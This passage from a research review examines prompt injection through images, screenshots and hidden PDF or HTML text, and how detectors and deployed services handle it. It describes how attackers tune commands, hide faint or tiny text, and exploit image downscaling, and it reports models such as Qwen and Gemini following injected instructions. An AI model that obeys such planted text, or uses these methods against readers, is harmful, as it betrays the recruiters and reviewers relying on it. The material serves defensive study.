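Liu and colleagues gave the attacker a much smaller budget. They wrote 16 candidate commands for each of their three operations (append, format and replace), ranked the candidates on 30 documents and tried them in that order on 60 others. With a budget of eight, an attack on a document succeeds if any of the first eight candidates produces exactly the requested output.

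When the attacker had one candidate command, Qwen3-VL-8B appended the attacker's text 37 percentage points less often with images than with text. With eight candidates, the gap was 3 points. Formatting attacks reached 100% success with both text and images. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite showed the same pattern for appending and formatting, but replacing its answer remained harder through images. For GPT-5-nano, the gap stayed significant for every operation, regardless of the number of candidates. A low success rate for one command can therefore mean either that the model resists commands in images or that the attacker chose a poor command.

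These extra tries matter more when a model reads the attacker's material often. A model may read a job applicant's document only once per vacancy, but the owner of a web page that agents visit every day can keep changing the wording and watching the results.

Knowing the user's question also helps attackers, and some questions, such as a recruiter's about an applicant, are easy to guess. On Qwen, replacement commands that referred to the question had success rates 18 to 30 points higher than general ones, across text and images. Repeating a formatting command once raised its success rate in images by 24 points, but made little difference for append commands.

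### Text hidden in the picture itself

Re-rendering puts an attacker's words in plain black type, but a page screenshot preserves a picture with the colours, size and layout the attacker chose. An attack that includes a picture can succeed where text alone fails. *Repeat-After-Me* simulated an OpenClaw assistant that was connected to a public chat channel and warned in its prompts not to obey outsiders. Tuned text alone made GPT-5.5 carry out the attacker's command in 0% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 32%. Text combined with a tuned image succeeded in 90% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 100% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

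The lines in that study were visible to anyone who looked at the image. An attacker who wants to hide text in a picture has to make it hard for people to notice but legible to the model, and these aims conflict. Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Image-based Prompt Injection*, measured the conflict on photographs with GPT-4-turbo, a model that was already old. None of 800 attempts succeeded at the smallest of five type sizes, and 38% succeeded at the largest. Text in nearly the colour of its background succeeded in up to 64% of trials with the best wording, but in no more than 10% when they blended it into the photograph pixel by pixel. The 64% would probably be lower in an assessment, because the model in this study received no user question that could compete with the hidden command.

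Newer models differ widely in their vulnerability to small type. With letters 8 pixels high, the attack in *Repeat-After-Me* succeeded in 7% of cases on Claude Opus 4.7 and 5% on GPT-5.5, but in 76% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two-point type is about that high in a screenshot at 300 dots per inch. A recruiter who uses Gemini therefore has more reason to take screenshots at a lower resolution.

Models do not generally read faint text better than people do. In *Making MLLMs Blind*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected 1,700 images containing harmful text, keeping only those in which at least two of three people could read it. GPT-5 extracted 4.0% of the low-contrast texts and 18.2% of the tiny ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted 5.5% and 40.2%. An attacker needs text that the model can read but the person doesn't notice, and the range of such text is narrower than the 64% might suggest.

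Medical researchers were among the first to test such text in a professional setting. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) reported 594 attacks instructing models to describe visible tumours as healthy tissue. The attacks succeeded 33% of the time on Claude 3 Opus, 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 51% on Reka Core and 67% on GPT-4o. Low-contrast text made the attacks less harmful on the two Claude models but not on the others. All four models have long been superseded, and they missed 17% to 41% of the lesions even without an attack.

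A later experiment with surgical videos used a false statement instead of a command. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) overlaid ten clips of visible bleeding with text saying there was none. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised the bleeding in every clip without the overlay, 77% of the time with conspicuous text, 93% when the text resembled a device readout and 87% when it was small and red. For o4-mini the rates were 80%, 50%, 50% and 73%, in the same order. Ten clips are too few to rank the text styles, but the result supports the earlier point that a model that tends not to follow instructions in images can still be misled by false claims in them.

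Asking models to reason step by step, which helps some models answer questions from images, did not reliably protect them here. With the conspicuous overlay, it raised Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy from 42% to 67% but lowered o4-mini's from 50% to 37%.

### Writing that appears when a picture shrinks

Many services shrink large pictures before the model receives them. Each pixel of the smaller picture depends on one or more pixels of the original, so an attacker can make an image whose text appears only after shrinking. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes working attacks of this kind on Google's Gemini command-line tool and several other products. The company used them to extract users' data.

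In a talk abstract for a November 2026 security conference, Reddy (2026) explains that anti-aliasing stops this attack. Anti-aliasing averages neighbouring pixels during resizing, so the attacker can no longer choose exactly which ones are kept. Reddy warns that many image-processing programs leave anti-aliasing off by default.

Resizing by averaging does not stop every version of the attack. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, generated textured scenes, such as foliage or woven cloth, whose larger shapes form letters. In their tests of defences, averaging lowered the attack success rate from 68% to 67%. An attack counted as successful if the model reported the hidden text from the shrunken picture but not from the 512-pixel-wide original, whether or not the model obeyed the text.

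In the main test, with 300 pictures and four commercial models, the average rate depended heavily on the final size.

| Width after shrinking | Hidden text found only in the smaller picture |
|---|---|
| 64 pixels | 58.75% |
| 128 pixels | 17.68% |
| 224 pixels | 6.85% |
| 336 pixels | 5.60% |

An ordinary page screenshot rarely shrinks a picture to 64 pixels wide. If a 512-pixel picture is three inches wide on the page, a screenshot at 96 dots per inch shrinks it to 288 pixels, and these attacks succeeded about 6% of the time at that size. The picture would have to be two thirds of an inch wide on the page to shrink to 64 pixels.

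The text may not be hidden from people, either. Zhao and colleagues define success by the models' replies and do not claim that the letters are invisible to people. Li and colleagues tested similar generated scenes. The people who checked those scenes could read the text, but GPT-5 extracted 0.3% of it.

The models also seldom acted on the text they read. When Zhao and colleagues placed their pictures on web pages, Gemini 3 Flash reported the hidden text in 67.67% of runs but took a harmful action in only 4.00%, compared with 2.33% for the baseline pictures. GPT-4o's rate of harmful actions rose from 1.67% with the baseline pictures to 3.67%. With 300 runs per condition, these increases are only five and six runs, which could be due to chance.

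Comparing several sizes of the same picture works better than averaging. A detector that rejects a picture if new text appears in the smaller copies lowered the attacks' success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%. The researchers then retrained the picture generator once on examples that had evaded the detector. The new pictures succeeded 42.5% of the time without the detector and 15.0% with it. But the detector rejected only 27.5% of the attacks, down from 40%, and one round of retraining is a mild test.

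### Reading a command without following it

Models may obey commands in images less often because they misread them or because they read them and ignore them. Liu and colleagues separated these explanations by giving models three tasks on the same page images: transcribing the injected command, identifying the action it specified, and, in a separate run, answering the user's question while the command was present. The last column shows how often the models carried out the command in that run.

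| Model and operation | Transcribed | Identified | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, append | 91.11% | 91.11% | 37.78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, format | 97.78% | 93.33% | 57.78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, replace | 95.56% | 98.89% | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano, append | 51.75% | 64.44% | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano, format | 54.44% | 55.40% | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano, replace | 36.58% | 85.56% | 2.22% |
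| Qwen3-VL-8B, append | 66.86% | 6.67% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, format | 71.97% | 24.44% | 2.22% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, replace | 75.56% | 48.89% | 76.67% |

Gemini could transcribe and identify nearly every command to replace its answer, but it followed none. GPT-5-nano transcribed about half of the other commands and also followed none, though it may not have followed some because it misread them.

Qwen's low identification scores are a poor measure of whether it understood the commands. With typed text, Qwen identified only 8.89% of the commands to append but carried out 73.17% of them. The identification task also required the exact marker, so a model could understand the request and still fail.

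The character recognition test described earlier also helps explain why Qwen rarely followed commands in page images. Qwen followed commands in the recognised text 41.80% of the time, despite recognition errors, compared with 1.11% for the page images. Correcting the errors in the command raised the rate by only 3.33 percentage points, which could be chance. Character recognition could therefore recover the words from the images, and Qwen treated them differently when it received them as text.

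Permission from the user also changed the outcome. Liu and colleagues used the same page images but told the model either that it could or that it could not carry out operations requested in the document. With permission, Gemini carried out every append and format command in both text and images, and Qwen followed far more of the commands in images than it did without permission. Even with permission, GPT-5-nano followed nearly all the commands in typed text but far fewer of those in images, so a lack of permission cannot fully explain its behaviour.

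Liu and colleagues also tested where Qwen stores a command by blocking the rest of the model's input, and the reply it was writing, from drawing on the positions that held the command. With typed text, the rate for appending fell from 90.63% to zero. With images, it fell only from 53.13% to 46.88%, and it reached zero only when they blocked the whole page. The likely reason is that Qwen's vision component mixes information across a page before the language component receives it, so traces of the command end up in parts of the page that show something else. If so, a defence would have to blank out the suspicious words in the picture before this mixing, because masking the region afterwards would leave those traces in place.

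### Teaching models to obey images

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed Pictionary, attribute the difference between text and images to training on typed instructions. If they are right, the difference should grow when developers train a base model, which has only learned to continue text, to follow instructions. On DirectInject, the researchers compared four base models with their instruction-trained versions. The table gives the attack success rates for both versions, in percent.

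| Model | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 9.5 → 26.2 | 0 → 11.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.4 → 69.0 | 0 → 4.8 |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 14.3 → 90.5 | 0 → 0 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 50.0 → 57.1 | 2.4 → 4.8 |

In every pair, instruction training raised the rate of following typed commands more than the rate of following commands in images. But the largest base model already followed 50.0% of typed commands and 2.4% of those in images, so instruction training cannot be the only source of the gap. The paired models also differ in everything else their developers did after the base stage.

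The explanation is not specific to vision, and a test with sound supports it. Converting the untrusted text to speech reduced the attack success rate from 27.3% to 1.3% for GPT-Audio-Mini and from 50.5% to 15.8% for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus.

In a more direct experiment, Zhang and colleagues drew 12,379 harmless written instructions as images and trained three open models (Gemma-4-E4B, Qwen-3.5-4B and Qwen3-Omni-30B) to carry them out. The training set contained no attacks. After training, the attack success rate on DirectInject with injected commands in images rose by 13 to 19 percentage points for all three models. The researchers left the image-processing component unchanged, so better vision there cannot explain the rise, although the language component may have learned to extract more information from what it received.

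The experiment had no control group trained on the same 12,379 instructions as ordinary text. The training might have made the models more obedient in general, so that image attacks succeeded more often even if the models learned nothing specific about images. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and say that testing text attacks as well as image attacks after training would help separate the two effects. The 13 to 19 points show that harmless training can weaken the protection, but without those comparisons it is unclear how much of the loss comes from the use of images.

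Models that operate screens are the obvious concern because they work from screenshots and their training rewards them for acting on what a screen displays, such as a confirmation dialog. Zhang and colleagues expect such training to narrow the gap between text and images, but they did not test this. The effect could be smaller than in their experiment if the training task still arrives as text and the screen only supplies the buttons to press. Developers might also train a model to distinguish a button it needs from a command planted beside it.

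An update that makes a model better at using screens could also make it more likely to follow an instruction written in a CV, without the recruiter being told. Attack success rates for visible or faint text therefore need to be measured again for each new version. Screenshots remove text that isn't drawn on the page, however the model was trained.

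## Benchmarks of hidden-text detectors and their false alarms

A recruiter who sends the model page screenshots keeps it from reading text that isn't drawn on the page, but doesn't learn whether an applicant hid anything. That requires a detector, which can miss hidden text or flag an honest document.

### Comparing the file with its picture

PhantomLint, the detector that Murray built for PDFs and web pages, looks for the render-parse gap in four steps.

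1. It extracts the text in blocks, such as paragraphs, and records where each block sits on the page.
2. It searches each block for passages that resemble one of ten stock phrases, such as a request for a positive review. A small model compares meanings, so the wording doesn't have to match exactly.
3. If a block contains such a passage, PhantomLint renders the smallest area of the page that holds the block and runs character recognition on the picture.
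4. It lists the words that appear in the extracted text but not in the recognised text. If any of them belong to the suspicious passage, it raises an alarm.

Limiting character recognition to the small area matters when a page also prints the suspicious words in plain view. Recognition on the whole page would find the visible copy, so the hidden copy would seem to be visible too.

PhantomLint's comparison doesn't depend on how the text was hidden, so it should also work for methods nobody has listed. Murray made 26 synthetic documents (16 PDFs and 10 web pages) that hid text in nine ways, and PhantomLint detected the hidden text in all of them. It also flagged all 113 real documents with a hidden prompt, mostly CVs and preprints, and none of the 6 documents whose prompts were visible.

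These perfect scores are better evidence that PhantomLint can handle different hiding methods than that it can handle different wording. Murray found most of the real documents by searching the web for phrases known from earlier hidden prompts, and at least one of those phrases is also on PhantomLint's list of ten. A hidden list of skills resembles none of the ten, so PhantomLint would probably never compare it with the page. Most of the hidden passages in the hireEZ CVs were such lists.

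To measure false alarms, Murray ran PhantomLint on the 3,257 papers accepted at ICML 2025. It flagged three, all wrongly, for a false-positive rate of 0.092%. In two of them, character recognition had failed on letters outside the English alphabet, next to words that resembled a stock phrase. The third had a long block of very small type. Murray had chosen these papers because ICML's organisers had reported hidden prompts in accepted papers, yet PhantomLint found none. The authors may have removed them before publication, or PhantomLint may have missed them.

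On a 2021 laptop, PhantomLint averaged 68.25 seconds per ICML paper and 43.75 seconds per document in the set of real prompts. Checking all of the conference's papers on one such laptop would take about 62 hours.

### Ordinary documents that look suspicious

Liu and Ming built a scanner that inspects a PDF's internal structure without rendering the page. It takes less than 0.3 seconds per academic paper, compared with more than 20 seconds for rendering and character recognition. They ran it on two collections of ordinary documents, and the table shows how many it flagged.

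| What the scanner looks for | 5,000 PDFs from the web | 4,722 academic papers |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted text that the file sets separately from the letter shapes | 0.46% | 0.02% |
| Hidden text | 0.48% | 0.11% |
| Ambiguous reading order | 1.53% | 3.08% |
| Fonts with incomplete Unicode information | 0.24% | 6.81% |

Most alarms on academic papers come from LaTeX, the typesetting system many researchers use, which often embeds fonts without a reliable Unicode table. The page looks right, but an extractor has to guess some characters. Liu and Ming inspected a random sample of 30 of these font alarms, and all were harmless. Columns and tables cause the reading-order alarms.

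Detectors rarely flag ordinary files for hidden text. A recruiter who cares only about hidden text could ignore the other rows, but would then miss remapped fonts.

The scanner's detection rate is much less certain than its false-positive rate. Each rule fires on the test file that Liu and Ming made for it, but that is a minimum requirement. The scanner flagged five of seven samples from a third-party attack toolkit, missing text in the file's metadata and zero-width characters, which it was not designed to find. Liu and Ming recommend using it to select files for a slower, closer comparison, not to block them. At most about 100 of 1,000 academic papers would need that comparison.

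The hireEZ study by Zhang and colleagues uses a similar sequence for CVs. Rules pick out text that is smaller than 4 points, nearly matches its background or leaves almost no ink on the page. A language model then classifies each passage as an attempt at manipulation or an accident of formatting. In their other detector, a vision model compares the page images with the extracted text to identify words missing from the images.

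Unlike PhantomLint, both methods can recognise a hidden skill list. But they pass the hidden text to a model that can follow instructions, so an applicant could try to use that text to steer the detector. PhantomLint's final comparison only matches words and doesn't follow instructions.

### How a benchmark can reward the wrong clue

A detector may learn to recognise traces of how researchers made its training examples, such as a marker that appears in every doctored file, instead of the hidden text itself. Thienpreecha and Subramanian designed CrackedPDFs to expose such shortcuts. It contains 29,322 one-page PDFs generated from 4,983 base documents. Hidden instructions appear in 9,774 of the PDFs, and the rest are clean originals and matched controls, which are harmless variants of the same base documents.

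Thienpreecha and Subramanian put all versions of a base document in either the training set or the test set, so a detector cannot succeed by memorizing a page. They also removed the markers used to check their injections from the main detector's input text. Finally, they retrained the detectors with randomly assigned labels, because a detector that still scored well would have been using a leak in the data.

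They report results mainly as F1, which here measures detection and not the word overlap in answers described earlier. It combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flags that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate).

A recruiter's detector that flags 8 of 10 doctored CVs and 3 of 100 clean ones has a precision of 8/11, or 73%, and an F1 score of 0.76. If only 10 of 1,000 CVs are doctored, the same detector flags about 30 clean ones, so its precision falls to 21% and its F1 score to 0.33. An F1 score therefore applies only to the mix of doctored and clean documents on which it was measured.

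One third of the 2,919 test files in CrackedPDFs contain an injection. A detector that flagged every file would have a precision of one third, a detection rate of 100% and an F1 of 0.5.

| Detector | F1 |
|---|---|
| PromptGuard, Meta's ready-made classifier, reading extracted text | 0.390 |
| Logistic regression on the file's structure | 0.502 |
| Fixed rules | 0.623 |
| XGBoost, a decision-tree method, on the file's structure | 0.651 |
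| Hybrid of structure and cleaned text | 0.960 |
| Word-frequency model on extracted text | 1.000 |

The word-frequency model's perfect score is the least trustworthy. The model relied on leftover markers and phrases typical of the synthetic files, so Thienpreecha and Subramanian do not count it as a success. Logistic regression did no better than flagging every file. PromptGuard scored even lower because it detected only 25.2% of the injections, though its F1 implies only about 38 false alarms among 1,946 harmless files.

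The hybrid detector found 971 of the 973 injections and wrongly flagged 78 harmless files, a false-positive rate of 4.0%. In a separate comparison of the same 973 injected files with 973 matched controls, it classified 95.9% of the files correctly. That leaves about 80 errors, which matches the total of 2 misses and 78 false alarms. If both tests used the same threshold, the detector wrongly flagged about 8% of the matched controls and almost none of the other harmless files. A user's false-positive rate would then depend on how many of their honest documents resemble the controls.

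The detector also gave the injected file a higher score than its control in all 973 pairs. A recruiter cannot use this result because an applicant's CV comes without a clean version to compare it with.

These results are consistent with Thienpreecha and Subramanian's argument against flattening PDFs before a security check. But they don't isolate the value of structure, because they don't include a text-only model trained on the same cleaned text. The hybrid's success might come mostly from the words. The hybrid also failed on some unfamiliar attacks. When the researchers held back acrostics, in which selected letters spell out the message, it ranked the injected file above its control in only 42.4% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance. With random labels, its F1 fell to 0.500, which is evidence against a leak in the data but doesn't show how the hybrid would perform on real documents,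 since the benchmark contains none.

### Detectors that see only a screenshot

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws mostly on injections from live web pages, which a browser agent in public use read between September 2025 and September 2026. The researchers kept the injections unchanged, rewrote the surrounding pages to protect privacy and made a clean copy of each page. This produced 38,675 pairs, of which 9,175 are for testing. Every page comes as HTML, Markdown (text with simple formatting marks), an accessibility tree (the outline that browsers provide for screen readers) and a screenshot.

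The next table compares each detector's best result on a text version of the pages with its result on screenshots. BrowseSafe-Guard is a pair of small models that Chen and colleagues trained for this task, one for text and one for screenshots. The other models received only a written detection policy. Because half the test pages contain an injection, the detection rates can be calculated from the published accuracy and false-positive rates. F1 scores are out of 100.

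| Detector | F1, text → screenshot | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 78.43 → 37.53 | 90% → 25% | 39.47% → 6.72% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.90 → 64.81 | 98% → 64% | 66.92% → 33.83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83.23 → 78.70 | 90% → 83% | 26.37% → 28.08% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.29 → 93.32 | 98% → 93% | 1.35% → 6.08% |

With screenshots, GPT-5.4 nano missed three quarters of the injections but also stopped flagging most clean pages. Its F1 fell by half because F1 counts detected injections but gives no direct credit for leaving clean pages unflagged. Flagging every page would be useless in practice, but it would give an F1 of 66.7, higher than GPT-5.4 nano and Haiku achieved with screenshots.

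Flash-Lite did only slightly worse on screenshots, so a general model can still detect visible injections in them. But it flagged more than a quarter of the clean pages in either form. BrowseSafe-Guard performed far better, partly because it had trained on 29,500 pairs of attacked and clean pages from the same benchmark. Training rewarded it for scoring each attacked page above its clean copy, which discourages it from relying on topic or layout. It may do worse on pages collected in another way.

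Chen and colleagues did not test the strongest general models on screenshots. On text, GPT-6 Astra had the highest F1 of the general models, between 91.30 and 91.55, and wrongly flagged 13.82 to 15.10% of clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged only 3.77 to 4.84% but found fewer injections, about 80% on HTML. Claude Fable 5.1 is harder to compare because it refused to classify 18% of clean HTML pages and 42% of attacked ones. Counting a refusal as a flag raises its false-positive rate on HTML from 6.53% to 23.57%.

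No model can detect undrawn text from a screenshot, because the text does not change the image. On pages with only undrawn injections, a screenshot-based detector's detection rate therefore equals its false-positive rate.

BrowseSafe++ was meant to leave such pages out. A language model checked that each injection appeared in all four versions of the page. If it was missing from any version, the researchers moved it, and they dropped the pair after three failed attempts. The screenshot scores should therefore measure how well detectors find visible injections, and they don't measure how well detectors find hidden text that leaves no visible trace in the screenshot.

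The benchmark's labels cast some doubt on this. According to the labels, 141 of the test injections are in hidden text, 121 in hidden form fields, 64 in HTML comments and 190 in data attributes, none of which a page normally displays. The labels may record where an injection was before the researchers moved it, or the check may have passed some invisible injections. These 516 pages are 5.6% of the attacked pages in the test, far too few to explain GPT-5.4 nano's losses, but they could account for most of the roughly 660 injections that BrowseSafe-Guard missed in screenshots.

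Models often follow injections that they can recognise. Fifteen models also carried out ordinary tasks on the attacked pages, and they followed the injection in 11,035 cases. In 74% of these, the same model had flagged the page when asked only to classify it. A separate screening call, which is a form of query splitting, could therefore stop many attacks, but it would also block work on every clean page it flagged.

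Screening is weaker against an attacker who revises injections. Chen and colleagues placed BrowseSafe-Guard's text detector in front of a Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agent, and it blocked 94.53% of the original injections. When an automated attacker had up to 64 attempts per task, the attack success rate was 84.18% with the detector and 93.55% without it. On clean pages, the detector also reduced the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed from 97.85% to 91.21%.

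### Supplying the HTML as well

Phishing detectors judge whether a web page imitates a real company to steal passwords, and some give a model the page's HTML, screenshot and address together. In *Clouding the Mirror*, Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026) tested whether a phishing site could mislead such a detector with injected text. They made 2,000 pages by putting each of 25 messages in each of eight places on login pages imitating ten brands. Some messages presented the site as a university training exercise, while others asked the model for an unusable reply. An attack counted as successful unless the model reported phishing in the required format.

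Without the messages, all four models recognised every page as phishing. With them, the attack success rate under a simple prompt ranged from 39.9% for GPT-5 to 84.7% for Llama 4 Maverick. Messages in metadata, comments and invisible page elements generally worked better than those in rendered text or images. Giving the models a screenshot did not remove the danger, because they also received the HTML.

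Koide and colleagues did not run the same pages with the screenshot alone. In a smaller test, they put faint text on 40 pages and used only screenshots for two simpler tasks. GPT-5 failed in 20.0% of cases when deciding whether a page asked for login details and in 12.5% when naming the brand. The model could therefore read some of the faint text, as in the earlier experiments with text close to the background colour.

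Their defence, InjectDefuser, leaves the injected text in place. It puts the page's content between markers with unpredictable identifiers and tells the model to ignore any instructions inside them. It can also look up the brand's genuine web addresses, which gives the model evidence the attacker does not control. A program then checks that the reply has the required format. The table shows the results with the simple prompt, then with InjectDefuser. The real sites are 225 doctored versions of 25 phishing pages.

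| Model | Attack success, test pages | Attack success, real phishing sites | False alarms, 250 ordinary sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.9% → 0.3% | 52.0% → 8.9% | 1.6% → 1.2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% → 26.1% | 70.2% → 25.8% | 5.2% → 4.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% → 61.7% | 77.8% → 48.0% | 2.0% → 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% → 36.7% | 67.1% → 20.4% | 6.5% → 25.2% |

GPT-5's accuracy rose from 60.1% to 99.7% on the test pages, all of which were phishing pages. Its false alarm rate hardly changed, since the difference between 1.6% and 1.2% is a single site. Gemma also resisted more attacks, but it wrongly flagged a quarter of the ordinary sites as phishing, so part of its apparent resistance may be a greater tendency to report phishing. All four models date from 2025, so the results probably understate what current models can do.

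The list of genuine addresses may account for much of the improvement, but Koide and colleagues do not report results for each part of InjectDefuser separately. A recruiter has no comparable list for checking a hidden claim that an applicant knows Python.

### Discarding hidden text or keeping it as evidence

Giving the model only a screenshot cannot lead to a false accusation of hiding text, because the model judges only the visible page. An applicant whose harmless PDF contains an odd font or a stray invisible word is therefore not penalised. But a dishonest applicant also escapes penalty, and can send the same file to another employer whose software reads the hidden text. Discarding hidden text is a greater loss for a phishing detector, because an invisible message claiming that a site is harmless is itself a reason for suspicion.

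Keeping the hidden text as evidence means accepting false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 CVs contain hidden text, in line with the roughly 1% that Zhang and colleagues found at hireEZ. At the CrackedPDFs hybrid's error rates, a recruiter would get 10 correct flags and about 40 false ones. PhantomLint's false-positive rate would produce only about one false flag. But PhantomLint searches for stock phrases, so if nine of the ten hidden passages were skill lists or other text without instructions, it would probably find only one of the ten. Dropping that search would expose the other nine, but then any word that character recognition misread could raise an alarm.

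Even a correct flag doesn't show why someone hid the text. Murray found a preprint whose hidden prompt asked AI reviewers to include a particular phrase, so that the author could identify them. A detector that checks only the file also can't determine whether an author or a conference organiser added the text.

A recruiter can keep evidence of hidden text in a CV without showing that text to the model that assesses the applicant. The model receives only page screenshots, while a separate program compares the file's text with the rendered page and reports any difference to a person. The program's report should not be quoted to the model, because that would reintroduce the hidden words that the screenshots removed. The comparison takes time, and someone has to check each flagged CV because the difference may come from an unusual font rather than an attempt to cheat.

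## Observations of real documents and deployed services

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers knew whether the model received text, page images or a PDF file. People who upload a PDF to a commercial service often don't know, because the service's software extracts the text, converts the pages to images or does both, and doesn't normally show users what it passed to the model.

### What services pass to their models

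Liu and Ming wrote short documents to test their 25 kinds of mismatch between displayed and extracted text, and sent them to seven commercial services in March 2026. The unseen text was an ordinary claim or answer, not an instruction. For example, the page might show one review code while the extracted text contained a longer one. A mismatch counted as exposed if the model used the unseen version in at least one of ten calls. For about 95% of the exposed mismatches, the model did so in eight or more calls. None of the 1,260 control runs, which used the documents with the mismatches removed, produced the false text.

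Each service was tested through its API, which other software uses to call the model, and through the vendor's web chat. The table gives the number of exposed mismatches out of 25.

| Service | API | Web chat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 19 |
| Grok 4.2 | 17 | 18 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17 | 14 |
| Qwen (Qwen-Long in the API, Qwen 3.5 in the chat) | 17 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 19 |
| GLM-5.1 | 14 | 14 |
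| Gemini 3 | 12 | 0 |

All seven APIs passed text from the file to the model. Only Gemini's web chat behaved as if it sent page images alone, and it stopped doing so between 80 and 120 pages.

The test cannot show whether a service sends the model only extracted text or also sends page images, because the hidden words reach the model either way. Kimi, Qwen and GLM extract the PDF's text in a separate step. The other four services appear to accept the file directly and may add page images.

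Luo, Zhang and Zhong (2026) tested remapped fonts on six platforms in February 2026 and found a similar division. Most of the platforms that relied on text extraction read the wrong words, while those that used character recognition read the words shown on the page.

Exposure can also depend on the company that hosts the model. GPT-5.4 had 21 exposed mismatches through OpenAI's own API but 17 through Microsoft's Azure cloud, which did not pass on text placed off the page or shrunk to almost nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 15 through both Anthropic's API and Amazon's Bedrock. Three Anthropic models of different sizes, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, had the same 15, so the cause is probably the PDF software they share.

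Unseen text can also reach models that people run on their own computers. Ollama and LM Studio, two popular programs for this, put unseen text into the model's input for 16 and 17 of the 25 mismatches, respectively.

Vendors also change this software and may not announce it. TrapDoc reported in 2025 that Grok's chatbot could not read white text, but by March 2026 its web chat passed on some form of unseen text for 18 of the 25 mismatches. GPT-5.5 had 18 exposed mismatches in the API, three fewer than GPT-5.4, because it no longer received off-page text and two kinds of extremely small text. Vendors have released new models since March 2026, so results from that month are weak evidence about their services in December 2026.

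Filters can give a false impression of safety. Kimi's service largely suppressed standalone hidden paragraphs but usually let through a few hidden characters attached to a visible line. A recruiter who tested it with one long hidden paragraph might conclude that it ignores all hidden text.

Converting a PDF to image files before uploading it is the surest way to give a model only what the page displays. Users who must upload PDFs can test the service by uploading a harmless file whose displayed and extracted text differ, then asking the model what the document says. Liu and Ming told their 16 PDF programs apart with only four such pages. On a live service, the answers show what kind of text reaches the model but don't reliably identify the program. The test file should be as long as the documents the service will handle, and users should repeat the test after updates.

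### Hidden text in real CVs

Whether this exposure matters in practice depends on how many real documents contain hidden text. Zhang and colleagues searched 196,682 CVs from hireEZ, with names and contact details removed. Of these, 83,277 came from a candidate-matching product between July 2024 and November 2025, and 113,405 from employers' applicant-tracking systems between July 2019 and December 2025.

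They used their two-stage detector, described earlier, with GPT-5 checking what the rules pick out. The detector flagged 2,030 CVs in total, 1.19% of those from the matching product and 0.91% of those from the tracking systems.

The researchers also ran their vision-based detector to check the flags. Both detectors produced results for 62,029 CVs from the matching product, and people then inspected samples from each group.

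| Flagged by | CVs | Inspected | Confirmed as manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Two-stage detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Vision-based detector only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

Many of the two-stage detector's false alarms came from decorative text, watermark fragments and unusual headers. The vision model sometimes labelled plainly visible text as hidden.

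Based on these inspections, about 86% of the two-stage detector's flags were correct. If that held for the whole collection, about 1,750 of the 2,030 flagged CVs contained deliberate manipulation, or 0.9% of all CVs. Zhang and colleagues call their figure of about 1% a conservative lower bound because the detector must miss some cases. But false flags inflate the estimate, and the inspection of unflagged CVs was too small to show whether missed cases outnumber false flags. Finding no manipulation in 100 unflagged CVs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, which would mean about 1,800 missed cases among the 61,151, more than twice as many as the two detectors found.

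Hidden instructions were much rarer than hidden keywords. A language model classed 90.5% of the flagged passages from the matching product and 95.7% of those from the tracking systems as data rather than instructions. That leaves about 140 CVs with a hidden instruction, or one in 1,400.

Applicants were hiding keywords in 2019, before employers commonly used language models for screening, so they were probably targeting ordinary software that searches CVs for terms in the job advertisement. In the tracking systems, the share of flagged CVs stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% until the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and fear of being caught caused the fall, but they have no direct evidence of applicants' motives. In the matching product, the estimated monthly number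 of manipulated CVs kept growing while their share fell, because more people applied.

General detectors of prompt injection did badly on these CVs because instructions were rare. The researchers gave three detectors the extracted text of 10,000 CVs, 100 of which contained confirmed manipulation. PromptGuard found 5 of the 100, and PromptArmor, which uses a reasoning model to check whether a text contains an injection, found 7. Each raised only about six false alarms. DataSentinel found 87 but also flagged more than 90% of the clean CVs.

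The mix of hidden text found in CVs at hireEZ suggests that page screenshots would work better than defences that search for commands. How much a recruiter would gain is less certain, because Zhang and colleagues' counts of manipulated CVs don't show how often the hidden text improved an applicant's ranking.

### Research papers and a simulated review

There is no reliable estimate of how many research papers contain hidden prompts. Schneier, in *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*, quotes a press report that found them in 17 papers, mostly in computer science, whose lead authors came from 14 institutions. The prompts were one to three sentences long and asked AI readers for praise. We can't calculate a rate from these cases without knowing how many papers the journalists searched. The scans of finished papers described earlier found almost no hidden text, but submitted manuscripts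 may contain more.

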